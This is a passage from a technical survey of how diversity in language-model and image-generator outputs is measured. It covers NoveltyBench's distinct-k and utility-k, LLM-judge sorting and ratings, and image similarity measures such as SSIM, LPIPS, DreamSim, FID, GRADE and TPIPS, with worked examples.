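Khoriaty and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve, from the surprise of the first output to that of the last. The starting point shows how predictable the outputs are individually, and how far the curve falls shows how much they have in common. Curves are comparable only if they are made with the same scorer and the same number of outputs. The number matters because a scorer given enough examples can predict even a varied set. In a test with 20 responses to one prompt, the total surprise of the last response rose steadily from 9.3 bits when all the responses shared one format to 77.8 bits with ten formats.

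## Counting distinct answers with classifiers and language-model judges

A researcher can sort the outputs into kinds and count the kinds instead of averaging distances. This count is easier to interpret than a mean distance, because a score of 3 means three kinds of answer. The hard part is deciding whether two outputs are of the same kind. Shypula and colleagues could decide this for programs by running them. For jokes, stories and advice, researchers use a trained classifier or a language-model judge, a language model instructed to sort or score outputs in place of a person.

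### NoveltyBench

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) calls two outputs *functionally equivalent* if a user who has seen one would gain little from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent under this definition. Outputs that differ only in style, tone or length usually are too.

The benchmark has 1,100 prompts. The researchers wrote 100 of them, such as "Tell me a riddle", and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. They labelled 1,100 pairs of model outputs as equivalent or different, then trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. The classifier matched the human label 79% of the time. An appendix gives 71%, but only the higher figure fits the reported F1 score of 0.811, which combines precision and recall.

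To score a model, a program sorts the model's outputs into groups one at a time. It compares each new output with one randomly chosen member of each existing group and adds it to the first group that matches. If none matches, the output starts a new group. *Distinct-k* is the number of groups among k outputs. It differs from distinct-n, which counts word sequences.

Distinct-k ignores quality, so the benchmark also reports *utility-k*. This score assumes that after each output, the user asks for another with probability p, called patience. Later outputs therefore count for less, and repeats count for nothing:

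$$\text{utility}_k=\frac{w_1\,\text{new}_1\,u_1+\dots+w_k\,\text{new}_k\,u_k}{w_1+\dots+w_k},\qquad w_i=p^{\,i-1}$$

Here wᵢ is the weight of output i, newᵢ is 1 if that output is the first of its kind and 0 otherwise, and uᵢ is a reward model's estimate of its quality from 1 to 10. The benchmark sets p to 0.8.

Suppose four answers are of kinds A, A, B and A, and each has a quality of 8. Distinct-4 is 2. The first answer contributes 8, the third contributes 0.64 × 8 = 5.12, and the repeats contribute nothing. The four weights add up to 2.952, so utility-4 is 13.12/2.952, or 4.44. Four different answers would score 8. The score also depends on the order of the answers, and would have been 4.88 if B had come second.

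### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models that have since been superseded, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, applied a version of distinct-k to newer models. Both teams drew ten outputs per prompt at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Test | Distinct-10 | Utility-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | NoveltyBench, 2025 | 1.76 | 2.36 |
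| GPT-4o | NoveltyBench, 2025 | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | NoveltyBench, 2025 | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Gemma 2 2B | NoveltyBench, 2025 | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | NoveltyBench, 2025 | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| GPT-6-Sol | MemBubble, 2026 | 3.67 | n/a |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MemBubble, 2026 | 3.58 | n/a |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | MemBubble, 2026 | 2.30 | n/a |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MemBubble, 2026 | 2.82 | n/a |

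In 2025, the smallest models gave the largest number of distinct answers. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest count, but its low utility suggests that many of its answers were poor.

The 2026 scores don't show that newer models have become more varied. Tan and colleagues used different prompts and replaced the classifier with a language-model judge. They also kept only prompts that had already produced varied answers in a trial with five outputs, using an entropy threshold of 1.4 bits, so no kind of answer could appear more than twice. The same model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 2.49 in the earlier test and 2.82 in the 2026 test.

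The newer scores also come from models with no record of earlier conversations. When Tan and colleagues gave the models a memory system that stored information about the user, distinct-10 fell by 25% on average. About 34% of prompts produced only one kind of answer with memory, compared with 6% without it.

To compare the 2025 models with people, eight of the NoveltyBench researchers answered the 100 prompts their team had written. They named eight different cars when asked for the best car to get in 2023, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of its published answers. Each person would probably have kept naming the same car if asked repeatedly, so this baseline measures variety across a group. Zhang and colleagues consider the baseline a low estimate of human variety because all eight people worked or studied at the same institution.

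Inspect Evals' *NoveltyBench*, a separate implementation of the benchmark, gave GPT-4o mini a distinct-10 score of 2.62 in December 2025, close to the original 2.65. The model's utility score was 3.55, compared with 3.11 in the original, probably because Inspect Evals used a smaller reward model to judge quality. Distinct-10 scores on NoveltyBench's own leaderboard are exactly 1 higher than those in the paper, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

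### Problems with sorting one pair at a time

Sorting works cleanly only if equivalence is *transitive*, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Equivalence based on usefulness to a reader isn't always transitive. Someone with a recipe for tomato soup may gain little from one for tomato and lentil soup, and someone with the tomato and lentil recipe may gain little from one for lentil soup, but tomato soup and lentil soup are clearly different.

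The number of groups then depends on the order of the recipes. If the mixed soup comes last, the other two have already formed separate groups, so the count is always 2. If it comes first or second, it shares a group with one of the others. The program then compares the remaining recipe with a random member of that group, so the count is 1 half the time and 2 otherwise. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) sorts solutions by their line of reasoning. It compares each solution with a single representative of each group and states that this assumes transitivity.

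Classifier errors also build up over many comparisons. Suppose the classifier misjudged a random 21% of comparisons. Ten answers of the same kind would then form about 2.1 groups on average instead of 1. Ten completely different answers would form only about 5.4 groups instead of 10, because the classifier has to distinguish each new answer from every existing group. Once there were five groups, a new kind of answer would have a 31% chance (0.79⁵) of starting a sixth.

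Real errors are less damaging than this. Near-identical texts are easy to match, and Llama 3.2 1B could not have averaged 6.74 if errors were random. But errors of this type still push high and low scores closer together, which can make models look more alike than they are.

A yes-or-no decision also ignores how different two answers are. Ten versions of one plot, each just different enough to start its own group, score the same as ten unrelated stories. The cut-off is adjustable in the software. Inspect Evals uses the original value of 0.102, and raising it would make the classifier treat more pairs as equivalent. Distinct-k also doesn't account for how common each group is, so Tan and colleagues report entropy as well.

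Finally, the labels reflect very few people's judgement. Zhang and colleagues annotated the pairs themselves, and their contributions list credits one author with this work, so the labels can't show how often other people would disagree. In Jain and colleagues' study, labellers agreed on only 74% of creative-writing pairs, so some of the classifier's apparent errors may be reasonable differences of opinion.

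*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained a different classifier on the same labels and reached 78%, which suggests that changing the network alone doesn't help much. The general-purpose models GPT-4o and o1-mini matched the labels less well than either classifier. This is a reason to test a language-model judge before relying on it, although newer judges may do better.

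### Sorting with a language-model judge

A judge can compare outputs in pairs or sort a whole set at once. Ten outputs form 45 pairs, so sorting them together takes much less work. It also prevents contradictory pairwise decisions, because every output has to go into exactly one group. However, if an output could fit more than one group, the judge may place it differently on another run.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) publishes a prompt for sorting a whole set of answers into groups. It tells the judge to ignore expressions of uncertainty and to give two answers the same group number only if each entails the other. In its example, two answers say that the capital of France is Paris and one says Berlin, so the correct output is 0, 0, 1.

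That rule suits factual questions but would be too strict for stories. Two stories with the same plot but different names don't entail each other, so the judge would count two groups where NoveltyBench counts one. The prompt's wording therefore sets the *granularity* of the sorting, or how small a difference starts a new group.

*Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) tested how fine a distinction a judge would make between pairs of causal hypotheses. When the two hypotheses differed only in a middle step of the causal chain, the judge labelled only 13% of the pairs as different. More explicit criteria helped it detect meaningful causal differences while ignoring changes in wording. Two studies that use the same judge with different instructions could therefore report different amounts of variety for the same outputs.

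Finer sorting can separate claims that belong together. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) compared grouping factual claims by strict equivalence with grouping them by looser similarity between embeddings. A judge rated the strict groups as more coherent, at 4.17 compared with 3.48. But the rate of claims wrongly left on their own was 13.8% for the strict method and 0.4% for the looser one. Each of these claims is counted as an extra kind, which makes the total too high.

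The method for grouping answers also has to suit the material. In *Functional Entropy* (2026), a classifier trained to detect entailment and contradiction couldn't form meaningful groups of programs, but sorting the Python programs by what they did produced between 1 and 11 groups.

Order can also affect a judge's decisions. In the tests on causal hypotheses, swapping the two texts changed 5.6% of the verdicts. At that rate, the verdicts on two or three of the 45 pairs in a set of ten would change. A simple check is to shuffle the outputs, sort them again and report how much the count changes.

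Repeating the sort tests whether a judge is consistent, but checking its accuracy requires comparing it with people. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) compared judges with two experts on 100 lists of five responses. The experts scored each list by how its responses grouped by meaning, and settled disagreements by discussion. The judge scores matched the experts' exactly for 66% of the lists and came within one point for 91%. A judge this accurate is more useful for comparing averages over many prompts than for scoring a single list. Other researchers have asked people to sort outputs into clusters, which tests the grouping more directly.

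### Asking a judge for a diversity score

A judge can also read a set of outputs and rate its diversity on a scale. This avoids a yes-or-no decision about whether two outputs count as the same, but a rating is harder to check than a list of groups, where a reader can see which stories the judge put together and disagree. Different judges may also use the scale differently.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, had five models rate the same 95 sets of ten answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement between the models, measured with Krippendorff's alpha as in Jain and colleagues, was lower for diversity (0.39) than for the quality of individual answers (0.59). All five gave the same diversity rating to about 5% of the sets. The team's main judge, Gemini 3 Flash, gave ratings 0.6 to 1.2 points higher on average than the other four did.

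The four OpenAI judges agreed with one another more than with Gemini. Models from the same company may rate in similar ways, so this doesn't show that Gemini was wrong. The test used outputs from only one model and one generation method, and agreement might have been higher on sets that differed more in variety. Still, with agreement this low, a second judge from another developer is a sensible check, and ratings from different judges shouldn't be mixed in one comparison.

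A judge's diversity ratings can also rise while other measures fall. In *Sparta Alignment*, Jiang, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained ten models together and compared their answers after the first and last rounds. The judge's diversity rating rose from 6.12 to 6.42, but embedding diversity fell from 0.178 to 0.142, and two measures based on wording also fell. Without human ratings of the same sets of answers, we can't tell whether diversity increased or decreased.

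### How judge, embedding and n-gram scores compare

In a larger comparison in the same paper, Chen and colleagues scored 5,809 sets of ten answers with three types of measure. The answers covered 60 conditions, one for each combination of three small open models, four collections of prompts and five generation methods.

Gemini 3 Flash rated each set from 1 to 5. The embedding score was the mean pairwise cosine distance. The n-gram score was the share of each answer's words that weren't part of a sequence shared with another answer in the set, averaged over sequence lengths from 5 to 12 words.

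The table shows rank correlations (ρ), where 1 means that two measures put everything in the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Measures compared | Averages for the 60 conditions | All 5,809 sets | Sets for the same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and embedding | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Judge and n-gram | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Embedding and n-gram | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The measures correlated moderately on the averages, at 0.55 to 0.67. The correlation between the judge and the embedding score depended partly on the embedding model. It was 0.67 with the team's default but 0.52 with one of the alternatives.

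The judge and the n-gram score agreed least. The n-gram score was close to its maximum for sets that the judge rated 2 or 3, so it could hardly distinguish them from sets rated 5. Ten stories can share a plot without sharing any five-word sequence. The embedding score rose across all five ratings.

Measurement noise doesn't explain the disagreement between averages. When Chen and colleagues split the prompts into random halves, each measure ranked the 60 conditions almost identically in both halves, with correlations of at least 0.97. Each measure's averages are therefore stable, but the measures capture slightly different things. Scores for individual sets are less reliable, as the disagreement between the five judges shows.

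Measures can agree about methods and still disagree about individual sets, because averaging cancels out differences between prompts. Suppose two measures score methods X and Y on the same three prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X, first measure | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Method X, second measure | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Method Y, first measure | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
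| Method Y, second measure | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Y scores one point higher than X on both measures, but prompt 3 has the most variety by the first measure and the least by the second. Either measure could be used to choose a method, but they give opposite answers about which prompts lead a model to repeat itself.

Chen and colleagues found a clear case of this when they measured novelty, which they define as how far an answer departs from the model's ordinary answers to the same prompt. The judge and embedding scores had a correlation of 0.91 across the 60 conditions, but only 0.38 among ten answers to the same prompt. For diversity, the drop in correlation from averages to individual sets was smaller, partly because the averages were less correlated to begin with.

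Chen and colleagues' diversity rankings of the five methods imply that two measures put about two in ten pairs of methods in opposite orders. Their conclusion that comparisons between methods hold whichever type of measure a researcher uses is therefore too strong for diversity.

Some of the reversals are large. One method, verbalized sampling, asks the model to list several answers with their probabilities. Another, the team's own, varies the model's instructions before each answer. For the smallest model on one set of creative-writing prompts, verbalized sampling had the higher embedding diversity score, but the judge rated its diversity at 1.5 and that of the team's method at 3.9. The judge also rated the quality of the verbalized sampling answers at only 1.1 out of 5, so some of the distance between their embeddings may have come from broken text.

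## Measuring variety in images, from pixels to named attributes

Image measures range from comparing individual pixels to comparing a single attribute, such as the colour of a car. Changes that viewers don't notice can have a large effect on pixel measures, and measures of content may not detect changes that are obvious.

### Pixels and structural similarity

If each pixel has a grey value from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the *mean squared difference* between two pictures x and y with N pixels is

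$$\text{MSD}(x,y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-y_i)^2$$

Suppose a picture shows a fence with vertical black and white stripes, each four pixels wide. Moving the picture one pixel sideways switches a quarter of the pixels between black and white, so the difference is 0.25. In another picture, a black dog covers 5% of the area. Replacing it with a white dog of the same shape gives a difference of only 0.05, although a viewer would notice the new dog and probably not the shifted fence.

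*Structural similarity* (SSIM) compares small windows at the same positions in both pictures. It combines their average brightness μ, their variance σ² (a measure of contrast) and their covariance σ_xy, which is high when light and dark areas line up:

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. SSIM tolerates a slight change in brightness, but it depends on alignment. Shifting the fence leaves its brightness and contrast unchanged but halves the covariance, so SSIM drops to about 0.5.

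Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, tested how well people notice small shifts in an image. Thirty participants judged whether pairs of 256-by-256-pixel images were the same. They answered "same" for 80.7% of pairs with a one-pixel shift and 93.3% of identical pairs. They knew that some pairs would be shifted, so casual viewers would probably notice fewer shifts.

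Ghildyal and Liu took 36,344 reference images, each with two distorted versions, and used several measures to decide which version was closer to the reference. They shifted both distorted versions sideways and counted how often the decision changed. The table includes LPIPS, a measure based on a neural network.

| Measure | Small images, 1-pixel shift | Small images, 3-pixel shift | Larger images, 1-pixel shift |
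|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 12.3% | 28.8% | 3.6% |
| SSIM | 13.1% | 32.7% | 3.2% |
| LPIPS | 6.8% | 9.7% | 2.8% |

The small images were about 64 pixels wide and the larger ones about 256. LPIPS did better on the small images, but its advantage at one pixel was slight on the larger ones. Ghildyal and Liu reduced its rate on the larger images to 0.7% by changing the network's design.

Pixel measures also make the opposite mistake. Blurring a picture changes the pixel values little, but viewers notice it easily.

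Images generated from different noise rarely line up, which is a serious problem when pixel distance is used to measure the diversity of an output set. Ten images of nearly identical dogs standing in slightly different places could get a high diversity score. A very small pixel distance is good evidence that two outputs are copies, but a large one is weak evidence that they differ in a way anyone would care about.

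### Distances fitted to human choices

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity. It uses a network that has already learned to classify photographs. Each layer of the network produces a grid of features, with a list of numbers for each position in the picture. LPIPS scales each list to length one and compares the lists at matching positions:

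$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\lVert w_l\odot\left(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw}\right)\right\rVert^2$$

Here ŷ is the scaled list at row h and column w of layer l, and H and W are the height and width of that layer's grid. The weights w_l set how much each feature counts, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The formula averages the squared differences over all positions in each layer, then adds the averages across layers.

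To fit the weights, the researchers showed people a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, colour shifts and compression. The patches were small partly to stop people from judging by the meaning of the whole scene. LPIPS therefore responds mainly to local colour, texture and edges, and their positions. If a dog moves from the left of a picture to the right, the LPIPS distance can be large even though the content is the same.

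In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) wanted to measure the similarity of whole images. They generated 100,000 sets of three images, using the same short prompt within each set. The images in a set differed in pose, viewpoint, colour and number of items, among other things. People chose which of two images was more similar to the third.

DreamSim joins each image's embeddings from three networks and measures the distance between two images as one minus the cosine similarity of their joined embeddings. Training adjusts under 1% of each network's parameters until the image that people chose is at least 0.05 closer to the reference image than the other one is. The penalty is 0.05 minus the gap between the two distances, or zero if the gap is larger. For example, if the chosen image is at 0.30 and the other is at 0.33, the penalty is 0.02.

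Fu and colleagues tested what DreamSim responds to by removing or changing parts of the images. The main object affected its scores more than the background did. Colour, shading and structure also had a clear effect, but mirroring the reference image had little. DreamSim is therefore better suited than LPIPS to output sets in which the same subject appears in different positions.

However, the training data left out disagreements, because Fu and colleagues kept a set of images only if at least six people judged it and all made the same choice. About 20,000 of the original 100,000 sets remained. The filter made the labels consistent, but it probably removed many cases in which one person would judge by colour and another by pose, where the variety wanted depends on the user.

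Averaging either measure over all pairs in an output set gives a diversity score. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used both averages to detect diversity collapse in image generators tuned to raise aesthetic and preference scores.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable, even when the metric has the same name. *Posterior Matching Distillation* (2026) computes LPIPS with AlexNet, while *It's Never Too Late* (2026) uses VGG, a larger network. For DreamSim, Kang and colleagues average the cosine distances between embeddings, whereas *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) averages the squared straight-line distances. If the embeddings have length one, the squared distance is twice the cosine distance, so the same images would score twice as high under the second method.

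### General-purpose image embeddings

Researchers also use embeddings from networks that nobody has fitted to similarity judgements. What such an embedding represents depends on how the network learned.

Inception was trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, so its embeddings mainly reflect the type of object. The classes include many dog breeds but very few kinds of people. The embeddings may therefore separate a poodle from a beagle more clearly than a doctor from a chef.

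**CLIP** learned to match pictures with their captions, so its embeddings reflect what captions tend to mention, such as the subject, the setting or a well-known style. Ten pictures that would all be captioned "a red apple on a table" are likely to have similar CLIP embeddings, even if the lighting, camera angle and shape of the apple vary.

**DINO** and its successor DINOv2 learned from images without labels or captions. Part of their training makes the embeddings of different crops of the same image more similar, often after changing the crops' colours. The embeddings capture objects, their parts and their arrangement, but tend to be less sensitive to small changes in framing or colour.

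DINOv2 can produce one embedding for the whole picture or separate embeddings for small patches. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) uses patch embeddings for its average distance and whole-picture embeddings for its Vendi Score. The two scores could disagree even though they come from the same network, because patch embeddings keep more local detail.

Some researchers measure variety with SSCD, a network designed to detect edited copies of a picture. Two separately generated pictures are rarely copies, so SSCD may score nearly all of them as different. *TPSO* (2025) reports average SSCD similarities of about 0.1 between pictures generated under the same condition. Its method aims to increase variety, so the low figure may partly reflect real differences.

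As with text, researchers can average the distances or compute a Vendi Score. Suppose one network gives every pair among eight pictures a similarity of 0.8, and another gives every pair 0.5. The same pictures then have a Vendi Score of 2.2 with the first network and 4.6 with the second, so an "effective number of images" means little without the name of the network.

### Measures that need reference images

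Other measures compare generated pictures with a collection of reference pictures, usually photographs. The best known is the *Fréchet Inception distance* (FID), which summarises each collection by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its Inception embeddings. With r for reference pictures and g for generated ones, it is

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

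Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A lower FID means a closer match, but a single number can't show whether a poor match comes from unrealistic pictures or too little variety.

With only one feature, FID equals the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations, so different faults can produce the same score. Suppose the reference pictures have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A generator with the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 has an FID of 0.25. So does a generator with the right standard deviation but a mean of 0.5, perhaps because its pictures all have an odd tint. A generator with the right mean and a standard deviation of 1.5 also scores 0.25, although its outputs vary too much instead of too little.

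*Precision* and *recall* separate these problems. Precision is the share of generated pictures that lie close to at least one reference picture in the embedding space, and recall is the share of reference pictures that lie close to at least one generated picture. The precision and recall that Friedrich and colleagues used for demographic groups are similar, but rely on a list of suitable groups instead of closeness between embeddings.

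Recall measures variety only relative to the reference set. Suppose 90% of the reference photographs show round biscuits and 10% show star-shaped ones. A generator that draws only round biscuits could reach a recall of 0.9. If the reference set were split evenly between the two shapes, the same generator would reach only 0.5.

Finding a suitable reference set is difficult. In *GRADE*, Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) point out that the reference is often training data, which may lack variety. There may also be no photographs that match a user's prompt. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) uses the Vendi Score because no reliable reference set was available.

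FID also needs many pictures. Inception embeddings usually have 2,048 entries, and eight pictures are too few to reliably estimate how that many numbers vary together. Researchers studying variety for one prompt therefore tend to use FID to check quality and another measure for diversity. *Posterior Matching Distillation* and *TPSO* both do this, and *TPSO* also reports recall as a measure of diversity.

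### Asking questions about named attributes

An embedding distance doesn't reveal what differs between two pictures. GRADE, the method that Rassin and colleagues propose, measures named attributes one at a time and needs no reference pictures. For the concept "cookie", it works as follows:

1. A language model writes six prompts that mention a cookie without describing it. Three are ordinary, such as "a cookie during Christmas festivities", and three are unusual, such as "a cookie in a volcano crater". The image generator draws 100 pictures for each.
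2. The language model proposes questions about the concept, usually about four, and lists possible answers. For "What is the shape of the cookie?", the list might include round and square.
3. A model that can read images answers each question for every picture and matches its answer to the list. GRADE discards pictures for which no answer fits.
4. For each question, a program computes the entropy of the answers and divides it by the highest possible value.

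If answer i has share pᵢ and the list has m answers, the score is

$$\text{GRADE}=\frac{-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i}{\log_2 m}$$

A score of 0 means all the pictures have the same answer, and 1 means every answer is equally common. If a generator draws seven round biscuits and one square one, and the list has four shapes, the entropy is 0.54 bits. The maximum is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, so the score is 0.27. The effective number of shapes is 2 raised to the power 0.54, or about 1.5.

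The score also depends on how many of the listed shapes never appear. The same eight biscuits would score 0.54 if the list had only two shapes and 0.18 if it had eight. The effective number would be 1.5 in both cases, so it is worth reporting alongside the score.

Rassin and colleagues applied GRADE to 12 generators, using 100 concepts and 405 questions. The average score was 0.57 when they pooled the six prompts for each concept and 0.44 for single prompts, so some of the variety in the pooled pictures came from changing the prompt. GRADE also shows exactly what a generator repeats. SDXL, for example, drew a man in 99.6% of its pictures of detectives. These generators are now old, but a result like this is much easier to check than a low Vendi Score.

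GRADE and the reference-based measures appear to capture different things. Rassin and colleagues took captions from the training data of three generators and measured how much the shares of each attribute differed between the generated pictures and the original ones. This difference was almost unrelated to FID, with correlations between 0 and 0.12 when FID used CLIP embeddings. Its correlations with recall ranged from −0.15 to −0.20.

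The negative correlations between recall and GRADE indicate very weak agreement, because a higher recall and a smaller difference in attribute shares both mean a closer match. Rassin and colleagues present them as disagreement. Each comparison used only 115 pictures per set, so noise in FID and recall may partly explain why the correlations are so weak.

### What the questions miss

GRADE measures only the attributes its questions cover. If they cover a biscuit's shape, colour and topping, a generator could show every biscuit from the same angle without lowering its score. Scoring each attribute separately also misses patterns across attributes, such as chocolate biscuits always being square.

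The lists of answers can cause errors too. Rassin and colleagues checked them for synonyms, but the published list of shapes for a bin includes both "round" and "circular". Suppose every bin has the same shape, and the model labels half of them round and the other half circular. With nine shapes on the list, the score is 0.32, higher than the score for the biscuits, even though the bins don't vary in shape.

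Rassin and colleagues tested GPT-4o's answers by asking three crowd workers about each of 1,000 pictures. GPT-4o matched the majority 90.2% of the time. Even this error rate can inflate the score when a generator has little variety. If all the biscuits are round but GPT-4o gets 10% of them wrong, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other three shapes, the score rises from 0 to 0.31.

Errors may also affect some generators more than others. For the shape of cakes, the model's answer differed from the majority's on 12% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 8.8% from FLUX.1-dev and 0.5% from SDXL-Turbo. Stable Diffusion 1.4 also had the highest overall GRADE score of the three, but FLUX.1-dev scored lower than SDXL-Turbo despite having more errors on cakes, so errors alone don't explain the ranking.

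Discarded pictures also complicate comparisons. In the check of 1,000 pictures, 115 had no suitable answer, usually because the object in the prompt was missing. Of the 12 generators, those with more unusable pictures tended to have higher GRADE scores (rank correlation 0.94). Rassin and colleagues suggest generators may become less varied as they get better at following prompts. Whatever the cause, anyone comparing GRADE scores should also report how many pictures the method discarded.

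Normalised entropy is highest when images are split evenly among an attribute's values. For example, one of GRADE's questions is whether a cake has been eaten, and a generator gets the maximum score only if half of its cakes have been. If a user wants a different mixture, a researcher can compare the same attribute counts with the target proportions instead.

### Comparing images in a stated respect

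Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more similar to a red square or to a blue circle. The answer depends on whether colour or shape matters. Users of image generators differ in which attributes matter to them. Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), in *T-DIG*, showed people pictures for the prompt "people sitting at a table with laptops and books" and asked what they would like to vary. One wanted different laptops and camera angles, another wanted the people to do different things, and a third wanted a range of ethnicities.

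*Text-Prompted Image Perceptual Similarity* (TPIPS) compares two images by an attribute the user names in a short phrase, such as "lighting" or "dog pose". Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, built it from a model that handles both images and text. Unlike GRADE, it doesn't need a list of possible answers, so it can measure gradual differences in attributes that are hard to divide into categories, such as lighting.

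The training data came from an odd-one-out task. People looked at three generated images and picked the one that differed most in each of several respects. Among three images of dogs, for example, one might differ most in pose and another in lighting. Each question went to five people, and the researchers dropped questions that at least three of the five couldn't answer. The full dataset has about a million votes.

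If two images are similar in the chosen respect, the remaining one should be the odd one out. TPIPS learns from this by turning the similarity between images i and j into the probability that people will pick image k:

$$P(k\text{ is the odd one out})=\frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\exp(s_{12}/\tau)+\exp(s_{13}/\tau)+\exp(s_{23}/\tau)}$$

The setting τ controls how strongly the probability depends on the similarities. Suppose the similarity in pose is 0.8 for images 1 and 2, 0.3 for 1 and 3, and 0.2 for 2 and 3. If τ is 0.1, the formula gives a 99% chance that people will pick image 3. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities match the votes.

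Wang and colleagues use a video in which a camera circles a teacup to show the effect of changing the phrase. They compare each frame with the first. The similarity for "number of cups" stays almost constant, but that for "cup handle position" falls sharply as the handle moves from one side to the other.

One version of TPIPS gives each image its own embedding for the named respect. Khanuja and colleagues use these embeddings to compute a Vendi Score (VS) for K images, and rescale it so that it runs from 0 to 1:

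$$D=\frac{\text{VS}-1}{K-1}$$

Four images with a Vendi Score of 2.2 in artistic style would score 0.4 for style but might score close to 0 for pose.

Two methods can rank differently depending on whether diversity is measured in general or in a named attribute. Khanuja and colleagues compared their own method, T-DIG, which rewrites the prompt to vary the attribute the user requested, with an earlier method, CADS, which adds noise to the prompt's embedding. With the generator Qwen-Image, CADS had the higher diversity score on DreamSim, a general measure (0.54 against 0.45), but T-DIG had the higher score on TPIPS, which measures differences in a named attribute (0.38 against 0.29). CADS makes images differ generally, including in ways the user didn't request. Its images also matched the original prompt less well, so some of the extra variety may have been unwanted. However, T-DIG used TPIPS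 in its training, which gives it an advantage on that measure.

TPIPS can't completely separate the named respect from the rest of the image. In one example, Wang and colleagues used the number of objects to compare images with a picture of two ducks. Other pairs of ducks scored as more similar than pairs of different objects, although the number was the same. A diversity score for one attribute can therefore rise because another attribute has changed. TPIPS also needs much more computation than LPIPS or DreamSim. It was trained on respects proposed by another model, and these may leave out differences that people care about.

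If the task is fixed, refitting a simpler measure may be enough. *CLPIPS* (2026) adjusts LPIPS using the rankings of people who were trying to recreate a target image. The adjusted version matched their rankings more closely than ordinary LPIPS did.

### Telling one face from another

Portraits can vary in clothing, setting and hairstyle while the same face keeps appearing. Khanuja and colleagues list identity among the specific kinds of variety that earlier methods tried to increase. Researchers usually measure variety in identity with face recognition. A program finds and crops each face, then computes its embedding with a network trained to give photographs of the same person similar embeddings. Two faces count as one identity if the similarity between their embeddings is above a chosen threshold.

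Suppose five of eight portraits of doctors show the same face and the other three each show a different one. Ten of the 28 pairs match, so the chance that two portraits picked at random show the same person is about 36%. Averaging the distances between embeddings avoids the need for a threshold to decide whether two faces match, but gives a number that is harder to interpret.

The threshold is a particular problem for generated faces. With photographs, researchers can check whether two pictures show the same person, but an invented person has no identity to check against. A generator might draw faces that fall just below the threshold and still look like siblings to a viewer. It may also be impossible to get a usable embedding from small, hidden or cartoon faces.

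Identity measures are designed to ignore most of the picture. Peng, Hariharan and Averbuch-Elor (2026) observe in *Composing People Together* that generated scenes with several people often fall into a narrow range of poses, camera viewpoints and arrangements. A set of such scenes could still get a perfect identity score if every face were different.

### Which changes each measure detects

The table shows how each measure is expected to respond when one thing in a picture changes and the rest stays the same. The crop is slight and keeps the main subject in view. Most entries are inferred from how the measures work and what their networks learned, so anyone relying on an entry should first test the measure on pictures that differ only in that way.

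| Measure | Slight crop | Object's colour | Background | Type of object | Person's identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel difference | Strong | Strong | Strong | Depends on the object's size | Weak |
| SSIM (on grey images) | Strong | Only if brightness changes | Strong | Depends on the object's size | Weak |
| LPIPS | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| DreamSim | Weak | Moderate | Weaker than for the main object | Strong | Uncertain |
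| Inception | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong for its own classes | Weak |
| CLIP | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Weak, except for famous people |
| DINO | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Uncertain |
| GRADE | If a question covers it | If a question covers it | If a question covers it | If a question covers it | Only traits such as gender |
| TPIPS | If named | If named | If named | If named | Facial features, if named |
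| Face recognition | None | None | None | None | Strong |

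## Testing text measures against human judgement

When two measures rank the same outputs differently, a third formula can't be used to decide which is right. Tevet and Berant, who separated form diversity from content diversity, also designed a test that several later studies have reused. They had people or models produce sets of texts with a level of diversity set in advance, then checked whether a measure's scores reflected that level.

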